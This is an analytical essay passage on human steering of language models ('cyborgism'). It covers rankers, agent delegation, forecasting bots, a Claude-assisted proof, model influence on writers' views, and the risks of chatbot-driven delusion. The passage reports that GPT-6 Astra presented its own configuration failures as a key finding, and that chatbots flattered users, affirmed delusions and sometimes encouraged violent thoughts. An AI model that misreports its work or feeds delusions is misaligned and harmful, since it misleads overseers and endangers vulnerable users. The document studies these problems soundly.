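The obvious way to help people who judge poorly is to let the software judge for them. If an automatic ranker's scores correlate with true quality at 0.6, its first choice from ten continuations will average about 0.92 standard deviations above the mean. That is twice what the poor judge in the earlier table could expect, and the user wouldn't have to read anything.

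But good rankers are hard to build for open-ended work. Pantheon's characters used a simple one. They generated a long list of possible comments, and further prompts picked the most surprising, because otherwise the characters repeated themselves. One user looked at the discarded comments and found many of them better than the ones Pantheon had shown. The user was brainstorming and would have welcomed obvious follow-up questions, which scored badly for surprise. A developer replied that they often had the same experience.

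The developers had also tried software that chose which character should speak. It kept picking the same ones, and their attempts to correct this became so complicated that they went back to choosing at random.

Even an accurate ranker takes over some of the steering. If the software generates a hundred continuations and shows the user the best five, its choice can convey up to 4.3 bits and the user's choice from those five up to 2.3, so the software does nearly two-thirds of the selecting. Over twenty such rounds, the software contributes up to about 86 bits and the user up to about 46.

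A base model also affects what a user sees, since it makes some continuations likelier than others, but it doesn't pursue an aim across the text. A ranker applies the same standard at every step, so a slight bias can add up. If it scores hopeful continuations slightly higher, all five it shows may be hopeful even when half of the hundred it ranked were bleak. A user who wanted a bleak ending might conclude that the model couldn't write one. Kees and janus feared this kind of hidden influence from agents. By their definition, a person working with such a ranker is no longer a cyborg, because the human isn't the only one steering.

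Many users wouldn't mind letting a tool choose for them. Someone who wants a decent cover letter cares about the letter, and a tool that chooses well would serve them better than Loom. But if a million people used that tool, it would be misleading to say that cyborg-style work had spread to them.

An interface could help people choose among a hundred continuations without making the whole choice for them. It could group similar continuations and show one from each group, which saves reading without deciding which group is best. It could also let users set the standard for ranking, as one Pantheon user suggested, and keep the rejected continuations one click away. Pantheon already lets people inspect how a character arrived at its comment and edit the instructions behind it. These options leave more of the steering to users, but they help only those who know what they want and take the trouble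 to look.

Researchers could measure how much control an interface leaves to its users by secretly biasing its ranker. They would ask people to write a story with an ending of their choice, record their plans, and randomly give half of them a ranker that slightly favours hopeful text. If stories planned as bleak ended happily more often in that half, the software would be partly determining the endings. The same experiment could compare three displays, which show all the continuations, one from each group, or only the top few. If independent judges also rated the finished stories, researchers could see how much control people give up for each improvement in quality.

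## Do more capable models make the skill unnecessary?

More capable models are making close steering unnecessary for work that people can easily check. Steering may stay useful when people don't yet know exactly what they want or when mistakes are hard to see, but the evidence for this from the strongest 2026 models is indirect.

### The human bottleneck

In 2023, a reader of *Cyborgism* cited Amdahl's law to argue that the person is the bottleneck. Every step would still depend on the person, so faster models would help less and less, and agents that work without a person would eventually overtake the pair. Someone replied under the essay, agreeing that agents would win eventually but saying nobody knew how far human-steered AI could get first.

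The gains run out quickly. If the model makes a share p of a job s times faster, instead of doing it instantly, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a report takes ten hours, of which six go on writing and four on deciding what to say and checking it. If the model speeds up only the writing, the person's four hours stay the same:

| Speed of writing | Total time | Person's share of the time |
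|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 hours | 40% |
| 3 times faster | 6 hours | 67% |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 hours | 87% |
| 100 times faster | 4.06 hours | 99% |

A model that is a hundred times faster saves only 32 minutes more than one that is ten times faster. If an agent could write the same report with an hour of instructions and checking from a person, that person would spend a quarter of the time an operator needs even with the fastest model. They could also start several agents at once, while an operator can read only one tree at a time.

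### When delegation goes wrong

This comparison assumes that the agent's report is as good as the operator's. But even an unreliable agent can save time if its failures are obvious. Suppose it succeeds 40% of the time, and the person repeats the hour's work whenever it fails. They will need 2.5 attempts on average, or 2.5 hours, which is still less than four. The agent has to succeed only about one time in four to break even.

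Repeated attempts help much less when failures are hard to see. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the share of bad reports that the person notices. If they accept every good report and rerun the agent whenever they notice a bad one, the share of accepted reports that are good is q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)). With q = 0.4, a person who notices 90% of the bad reports ends up with a good one 87% of the time. Someone who notices only 10% gets a good one 43% of the time, compared with 40% if they simply accepted the first attempt. But if q rises to 0.9, the person who notices only 10% still gets a good report 91% of the time. Hidden errors are therefore a reason to steer agents closely only while agents make a lot of them.

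Steering also has to make errors easier to spot. An operator may catch a false step before later paragraphs depend on it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who were more involved understood their work better. But someone who can't recognise a false step in a finished report may not recognise it in a draft either.

Unclear goals are a better reason to keep a person involved. To delegate a report, someone has to be able to say what a good one would contain, and people often learn this only by reading several versions and disliking most of them. Janus couldn't have asked an agent for the operating manual that appeared in one of the stories, because Janus hadn't planned it. In work like this, choosing between versions is most of the job, and a person who skipped it would get a result before deciding what they wanted.

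### What people added to earlier systems

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

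The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. People who know more than the system can presumably tell when to ignore it, while people who know less often overrule it when it is right.

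Human-AI combinations also did worse on decisions (−0.27) than on creating content (+0.19). The figure for creating content is encouraging for cyborg-style work, but it comes from only about a tenth of the results, and its interval includes zero.

Most of these experiments gave people a recommendation from an older system and asked for a decision, so they provide little evidence about steering a language model's text. The pattern is still discouraging for human partners, because when a model overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where combining the two helped to the group where it hurt.

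In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 chess tournament in which people could use any computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than a chess supercomputer. Two amateurs with three computers won, and Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines. Kees and janus later made a very similar claim about operators.

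Engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing in ordinary play. Suppose a person and an engine choose different moves in a hundred positions, and the engine's move is better in 95 of them. A person who always overrules the engine will make five moves better and 95 worse. They can help only by recognising the five, which gets harder as those positions become rarer and stranger. The amateurs' skill didn't spread to other players, and it stopped being worth learning, at least for winning games.

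Chess is an easy case for the objection because everyone agrees on the goal and the result is clear by the end of the game.

### Do forecasters improve on the best bots?

Forecasting is a harder case. The goal is clear, but nobody can check an answer until the event has happened or failed to happen.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

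Other comparisons also show AI models performing close to top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

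When bots and human forecasters are equally accurate, the bots are faster and cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, Alexander asked a bot whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A second bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander estimates that a human team would take weeks to answer such a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

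These contests pit people against bots, so they can't show whether a person and a bot together would beat the bot working alone. The people may also be using AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, thinks the open question is how much human supervision the bots still need.

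A person can improve a bot's forecasts, even if the person is less accurate, as long as their errors are not too closely correlated with the bot's. Error here means the difference between a forecast and the best possible forecast, and we assume that neither side's errors lean consistently in one direction. If the person's and the bot's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two forecasts lowers the mean squared error by 10%. If the person's errors are larger, giving their forecast some weight helps only if the correlation is below the bot's typical error divided by the person's. The correlation must therefore be below 0.8 if the person's errors are 1.25 times as large as the bot's, and below 0.5 if they are twice as large.

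A person can improve the forecasts of a slightly better bot if the two make different mistakes. This becomes harder as bots improve, and an ordinary person may already be too inaccurate to help. Wilson found that adding weaker bots to a team of bots made it worse. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind.

This kind of help doesn't require cyborg-style work, since software can average two numbers. Close collaboration might even reduce the benefit, because the person may come to share the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh et al., 2026) cites research by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the group's combined judgement worse.

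Chakravorti and colleagues tested a looser kind of combination, in which researchers and trained software agents bet against each other on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The mixed markets did as well as or better than markets of agents alone in four of six fields, but not in marketing or education. This is weak evidence about today's models because the agents were not language models and there were only five studies per field. The experiment dates to April 2023, according to *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review whose first author uses a pseudonym.

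Ming's nine cyborgs are the most direct evidence that conversation with a model can improve a forecast, but their lead over the models alone was fragile. In a better test, professional forecasters would record their forecasts before seeing those of one of the best current bots, and could revise them after talking to the bot. Researchers could then compare the revised forecasts with the bot's own and with a simple average of the bot's forecast and the person's original one. If the revised forecasts were no better than the average, the conversation would have added nothing beyond what averaging provides.

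People may have more to add on unusual questions. Alexander says conditional forecasts remain a challenge, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, as well as its probability. A person exploring alternatives may not know at the start which question they want to ask.

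Experts may also have reasons to overrule a bot, though it's hard to tell good reasons from stubbornness. Alexander asked two bots for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which Alexander's movement is working towards. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander set them aside because the question was so unlike those the bots had answered well, but admitted that rejecting the bots' answers the first time they were unwelcome was "a bad look".

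### What the strongest models still miss

Models do worse on open-ended work, which has no final score to aim for. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests them on tasks its staff do and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

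One of their mistakes shows why a knowledgeable partner might still matter. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up could have looked fine to a reader who didn't ask why so many runs had failed. Someone who knew the subject and was watching the experiment might have noticed the problem within minutes.

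*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test in which none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

An operator's habits could correct these faults. Someone who generates several versions and recognises the best one doesn't have to rely on the model's first attempt or its assessment of its own work. But an employee might do just as well by waiting for the agent to finish and then fixing the result, which would take less time than steering. Epoch's scores show that a person could improve the work, but not whether they should do so while the agent is working or afterwards.

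Skilled users also have less room to improve on what a model produces alone. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the October and November scores are comparable, the share of standards that the best model missed fell from 35% to 18% in less than a month. The last few percent may matter most, because a company can't simply hand a task to a model if an expert still has to find one hidden mistake.

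### Guiding Claude to a proof

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had far more to offer a model than most people do. On 20 November 2026, he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

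By Alpöge's account, the human contribution came mostly at the start. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge was amazed by Claude's proposal to chain a certain construction a number of times that grew with the size of the problem. Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of one area of mathematics the proof depends on.

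This suggests that an expert can be valuable for choosing a direction even when the model is better at nearly everything that follows. Knowledge of the subject also seems to have mattered a great deal, since someone who knew only how Claude behaves is unlikely to have thought of combining those two methods. But there was no comparison case, so Claude might have found the same route without Alpöge, or with a less gifted guide who suggested a hundred directions and let it try them all. People can also misjudge their own contribution, as METR's developers misjudged how much AI had helped them.

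The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step, so Alpöge did not need to catch Claude's errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate checks finished the next day without finding an error. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects similar methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. If so, steering for correctness will lose its value first in work like this, where the goal is exact and a failed attempt uses up only computing time.

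Understanding the proof is now the slow part, in Amdahl's terms, because it has not sped up the way proving the theorem has. Alpöge announced the proof before mastering the mathematics around it, and hopes to simplify and explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still assumes thirteen statements without proof. The computer's result is enough for people who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true. Those who wanted to learn why it is true still have most of the work ahead of them, and may find close conversation with a model useful.

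### Easier to use, harder to steer

Better models help beginners because they work well even with clumsy prompts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a rambling request for "the most impressive thing" to share with readers, with hardly any detail about what it should be. Without further feedback, the model produced a video that Mollick considered about the level of a human expert.

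This makes framing, the operator's skill at writing a good opening, less valuable. Suppose a careless prompt to an older model gets a result that scores 4 out of 10, and a skilled prompt gets an 8. If a newer model raises those scores to 8 and 9, everybody is better off, but the advantage of skilled prompting falls from four points to one.

Judging the output may not get easier in the same way. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps in Fable 5.2's ability are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. A user who could once spot a bad answer by its invented facts now has to notice when an otherwise competent report misses the point. The user has fewer answers to correct but needs to know more about the subject to correct them.

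The models that need the least skill to use also give users less to choose from. Tuned models tend to give similar continuations, as earlier comparisons showed, and an agent makes most of its choices before the user sees anything. The user can still stop the agent, change its goal or ask for another version, but may not be able to redirect the work by changing a few words partway through.

Operators who want that kind of control need a base model, and they can't count on a company to keep one available. In March 2023, a month after *Cyborgism* appeared, OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 from general use with a few days' notice, though it later let researchers apply for access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't generally offer outsiders the base versions of their leading models.

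Several developers have published large base models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, both from 2024, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, from 2025. A company can't take back copies that people already have, so an operator could keep practising on one of these for years. But most people would have to rent computers or find a company that hosts the model, because stored at one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 405 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi-K2-Base, with about a trillion parameters, needs about 1,000. A 14-billion-parameter base model such as Qwen's can run on a good home computer, but it is much less capable.

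An operator may therefore have to choose between an older model with more variety and a newer one with better answers. In the earlier invented example, a good judge who picked from ten of a base model's continuations could expect a quality of 7.8. A tuned model with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give that judge better results if its average quality were above 7.1. For a poor judge, the average would only have to be above 5.7.

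Ordinary users will therefore probably stop using base models well before experts do, and many never had a reason to use them. Experts would have less reason to switch if they could use the base version of the newest model, because its average output would probably be better too. Whether their skill stays useful depends partly on what models can do and partly on which models companies release.

### Spread or obsolescence

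If millions of people can soon get results that once took an expert operator, the skill may have spread, or it may no longer be needed. Automatic gearboxes helped more people drive by making clutch control unnecessary. Counting the people who produce good work with AI would not show which had happened.

Researchers could test whether the skill is spreading or becoming obsolete by giving the same tasks every year to expert users, beginners and an AI agent working alone. If the beginners caught up with the experts and both groups stayed ahead of the agent, the skill would have spread. If the agent caught up with both groups, the skill would be obsolete for those tasks, however many people still had it. The tasks should include some whose answers a computer can check and some in which people start without a clear goal, because the skill could become obsolete for one kind of work and remain useful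 for the other.

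## What can go wrong when more people work this closely with a model?

A model can change what people write and believe without their noticing. Experiments have found this after only minutes of use, which makes it the best-supported reason for caution about spreading cyborg-style work. Some heavy chatbot users have also developed serious delusions, though nobody knows how often this happens to operators of base models. Kees and janus worried that their tools would speed up the development of dangerous AI, but that is now a weaker reason to keep the tools private.

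### Who is steering?

According to *Cyborgism*, only the human in a cyborg steers the text, because a base model never makes a less accurate prediction in order to influence what comes later.

Readers soon challenged the claim. One thought it contained an important truth but needed qualification to be correct, because the text also takes a direction while the model is writing. Another thought the most fundamental objection was that we don't know how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. A third thought the person and machine might develop goals that neither had before, and expected no obvious struggle between them.

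Kees and janus had conceded some of this in the essay, where they saw a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has defined agency well enough to rule such systems out. One commenter replied that any system with a human in it has the same problem, and that solving it was the point of the project. Another noted that the human's slowness limits both how useful a cyborg can be and how much damage it can do.

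Janus almost always expects the purpose of a text to change along the way, and even away from the computer, janus kept thinking about questions the model had raised. Suppose an operator sets out to defend a policy and two hours later has an essay attacking it. She may have found a decisive objection, or the model may have produced more attacks than defences, and she might not be able to tell which.

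A writer who chooses among a model's continuations may control only the features she pays attention to, while the model's tendencies determine the rest. Suppose 80% of a model's continuations about social media concern its harms. If she wants a paragraph about a benefit, a batch of ten will contain at least one 89% of the time, so she can easily get one despite the model's tendency. But if she chooses only for style, about 80% of her paragraphs will be about harms.

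### How models influence writers

The experiment closest to cyborg-style work is in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), which analysed records of 1,291 people writing short essays about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for about two seconds. The assistant had instructions to favour one side, which varied from person to person.

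People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because reading suggestions took time. They also tended to write about the topics the assistant suggested. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. People who saw a suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

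Some of this link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, since a person who begins writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids most of this problem. People with the positive assistant wrote more about benefits, and people with the critical one wrote more about harms.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had used such an assistant. Many felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But one had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media and ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another disliked the view in the suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still influenced what that person wrote about. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, in which people consider whether they agree with a suggestion instead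 of asking themselves what they think.

Janus's method takes reactive writing further, since the operator often writes almost nothing. But the operator has some protection, because they decide when to generate text and can compare several continuations, which is close to what Bhat and colleagues recommend. Base models also usually have no instructions to take a side. Still, comparing continuations won't reveal a bias they all share.

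An assistant's influence on its users can outlast the writing session. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, in which a biased assistant moved users' opinions towards its position, as measured by a survey afterwards. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help. Autocomplete suggestions had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, and the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions shifted too. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

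Researchers had biased those assistants on purpose, but a model may not need a persuasive aim to affect people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of up to ten minutes with an AI thinking partner briefly moved people's priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short discussions could push moral judgements in a chosen direction, and that the change was still growing two weeks later. An ordinary base model seems more like the thinking partner in the first study, but an operator may spend hundreds of hours with it.

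### Would an expert notice?

People can edit a model's text, but often they don't. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave an AI their views on political questions and were then told to edit the paragraph it wrote until it reflected their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. Many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate, so people who left them unchanged didn't necessarily accept a distortion.

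People who work closely with a model may not notice how it changes their own thinking. Janus argues that cyborgs are the best human overseers of AI because people who know a model well notice when it behaves strangely. That is plausible, but an expert can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions, as Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*. Requarth describes an experiment in which a false asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents mostly denied it. In another study, people who knew more about AI were more confident in their work with ChatGPT but worse at judging how well they had done.

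None of this research followed operators or tested a skill built over months. Requarth knows of no study that has tracked scientists using AI in their own field to look for changes they failed to detect. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled studies of repeated AI use typically last only weeks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated use, people found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it with each session. If trust grows faster than skill, experience could make an operator easier to influence. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

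Operators could protect themselves by writing down their view and their reasons before generating anything. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. To check how well this works, researchers could use the same kind of test as for a biased ranker and secretly add a sentence favouring one side to the model's context.

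A model's undetected influence on its users matters more as more people use it, because a thousand people's separate biases partly cancel out, while a bias in a model they all use does not. Encouraging operators to use several base models would help, as long as the models don't share the same bias.

### Immersion and delusion

Some early users found this kind of work mentally taxing. Commenting on *Cyborgism*, one described losing the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the controller and feels like the character. In that state, cruel lines from generated characters can cause real hurt, and a model will sometimes produce such lines by chance. The same user warned about lost sleep and despair. Because a model tends to continue negative thoughts, the user advised steering towards solutions and not getting stuck in a gloomy branch of the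 text. Another commenter, however, felt most completely themselves when their thoughts mixed with an AI's.

Janus had felt this merging too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, but also argued that seeing many branches at once offers some protection. If a character declares love in one continuation and contempt in the next, it is harder to believe that someone behind the text means either. A chat user normally sees one reply from what looks like one person.

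Even so, janus was affected by generated text that felt true, and thought people should become cyborgs only if they were psychologically healthy and resilient and understood that it involved "gazing into the abyss". Janus reported no ill effects from hundreds of hours with models. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who were harmed are less likely to promote the method.

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. One of the 19 died by suicide. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. When users expressed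 violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

Moore and colleagues chose people who had already come to harm, so their study can't show how often heavy use leads to delusions. They also cite Olsen and others, who reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part, but that count doesn't give a rate among users either.

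In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. These conversations did not necessarily cause harm, but 0.048% of all the conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss a change that took months.

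The risk depended a lot on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Someone using a base model for technical research may therefore face less risk than someone using a chatbot for company. The risk of Janus's kind of work is harder to judge. Nine of the 19 people Moore and colleagues studied had developed pseudoscientific theories, and nine had discussed AI sentience. An operator may deliberately explore new theories and artificial minds, so they need to be able to tell a discovery from a convincing but false idea.

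### Do these harms apply to base models?

Models flatter users partly because of how they are tuned. Sharma and colleagues explain that training a model on people's ratings can reward it for agreeing with them. They also found that users approved more of conversations with greater potential for harm. The problem persists in newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current models on conversations from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

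An operator can make a base model agree with them by choosing which continuations to keep, even though the model has had no training to please its user. Suppose a model supports the operator's pet theory in one continuation out of ten. A batch of twenty will contain at least one supportive continuation 88% of the time. If the operator keeps that one, the theory becomes part of the context and further support becomes more likely. The same process can deepen despair if a person keeps choosing the bleakest branch because it feels true.

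Seeing the alternatives may not always dispel the illusion, either. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues pasted a message into many separate conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality, revising it along the way. The chatbot told them they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Someone who takes variation as a sign of a personality struggling to emerge may believe in that personality more strongly after seeing ten versions.

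Base models also lack the training that leads chatbots to discourage self-harm or suggest outside help. Even the chatbots Moore and colleagues studied did so in only 56% of cases where users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. So base models may flatter people less but respond worse to someone in a crisis.

Janus's condition that only resilient people take part might work in a small group whose members know each other, but nobody screens people who download a model. A trial comparing people on Loom with people using a chatbot should therefore also track sleep, mood and unusual beliefs. With 100 people in each group, it could detect common problems such as lost sleep but would probably miss rare ones, since a harm that affects one person in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a group that size. If access widens, users would need clear warnings and a way to report harm.

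### Should the tools stay private?

The group of operators was small partly by choice. Kees and janus thought the greatest danger in their plan was that the methods would also help capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. If avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools wasn't enough, they were prepared to keep code secret, restrict access or abandon the project. They saw that these restrictions would be hardest to maintain if the methods worked well.

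Kees and janus had some hope that the tools would help alignment research more than capabilities research. They described alignment research as wordy and philosophical, and capabilities research as mostly trial and error with quick feedback. Exploring ideas in a branching text seems better suited to alignment research, though they thought capabilities researchers might also benefit a lot from better thinking.

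Secrecy also keeps the tools from most alignment researchers. Suppose a tool makes alignment research 20% faster and capabilities research 5% faster. If everyone has it, alignment gains about 14% relative to capabilities (1.20 / 1.05). If only one alignment researcher in ten has it and no capabilities researcher does, alignment gains about 2%, so publishing is better on this measure. If the tool speeds up both kinds of research by 20%, publishing gives alignment no relative gain, and secrecy is slightly better. Even in the first case, publishing brings powerful AI sooner, which Kees and janus wanted to avoid.

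The case for secrecy was stronger in early 2023. More than a billion people now use capable AI assistants, and AI companies have agents that can do much of a task without close steering. Those companies also have the base versions of their models and could easily build a branching interface. Versions of Loom are already public. Keeping another version private would mostly inconvenience people outside the companies and do little to slow the research Kees and janus feared.

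Secrecy would matter more if expert operators could produce important ideas that neither people nor agents find alone, but nobody has yet shown that they can. Developers of a new method or course could test it on both alignment and capabilities problems before publishing it. If it helped much more with capabilities, they would have a specific reason to withhold it.

Kees and janus also expected that people would be tempted to collect data on how humans steer models and use it to automate the human's part. This worry has held up better. Each choice on Loom creates a record of which of several continuations a person preferred. If 10,000 people each practised for fifty hours at 36 choices an hour, they would produce 18 million such records. Janus wanted to use this kind of data to build personal models for operators, but a company could use it to train agents. Operators who run both Loom and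 a downloaded base model on their own computers can keep these records to themselves.
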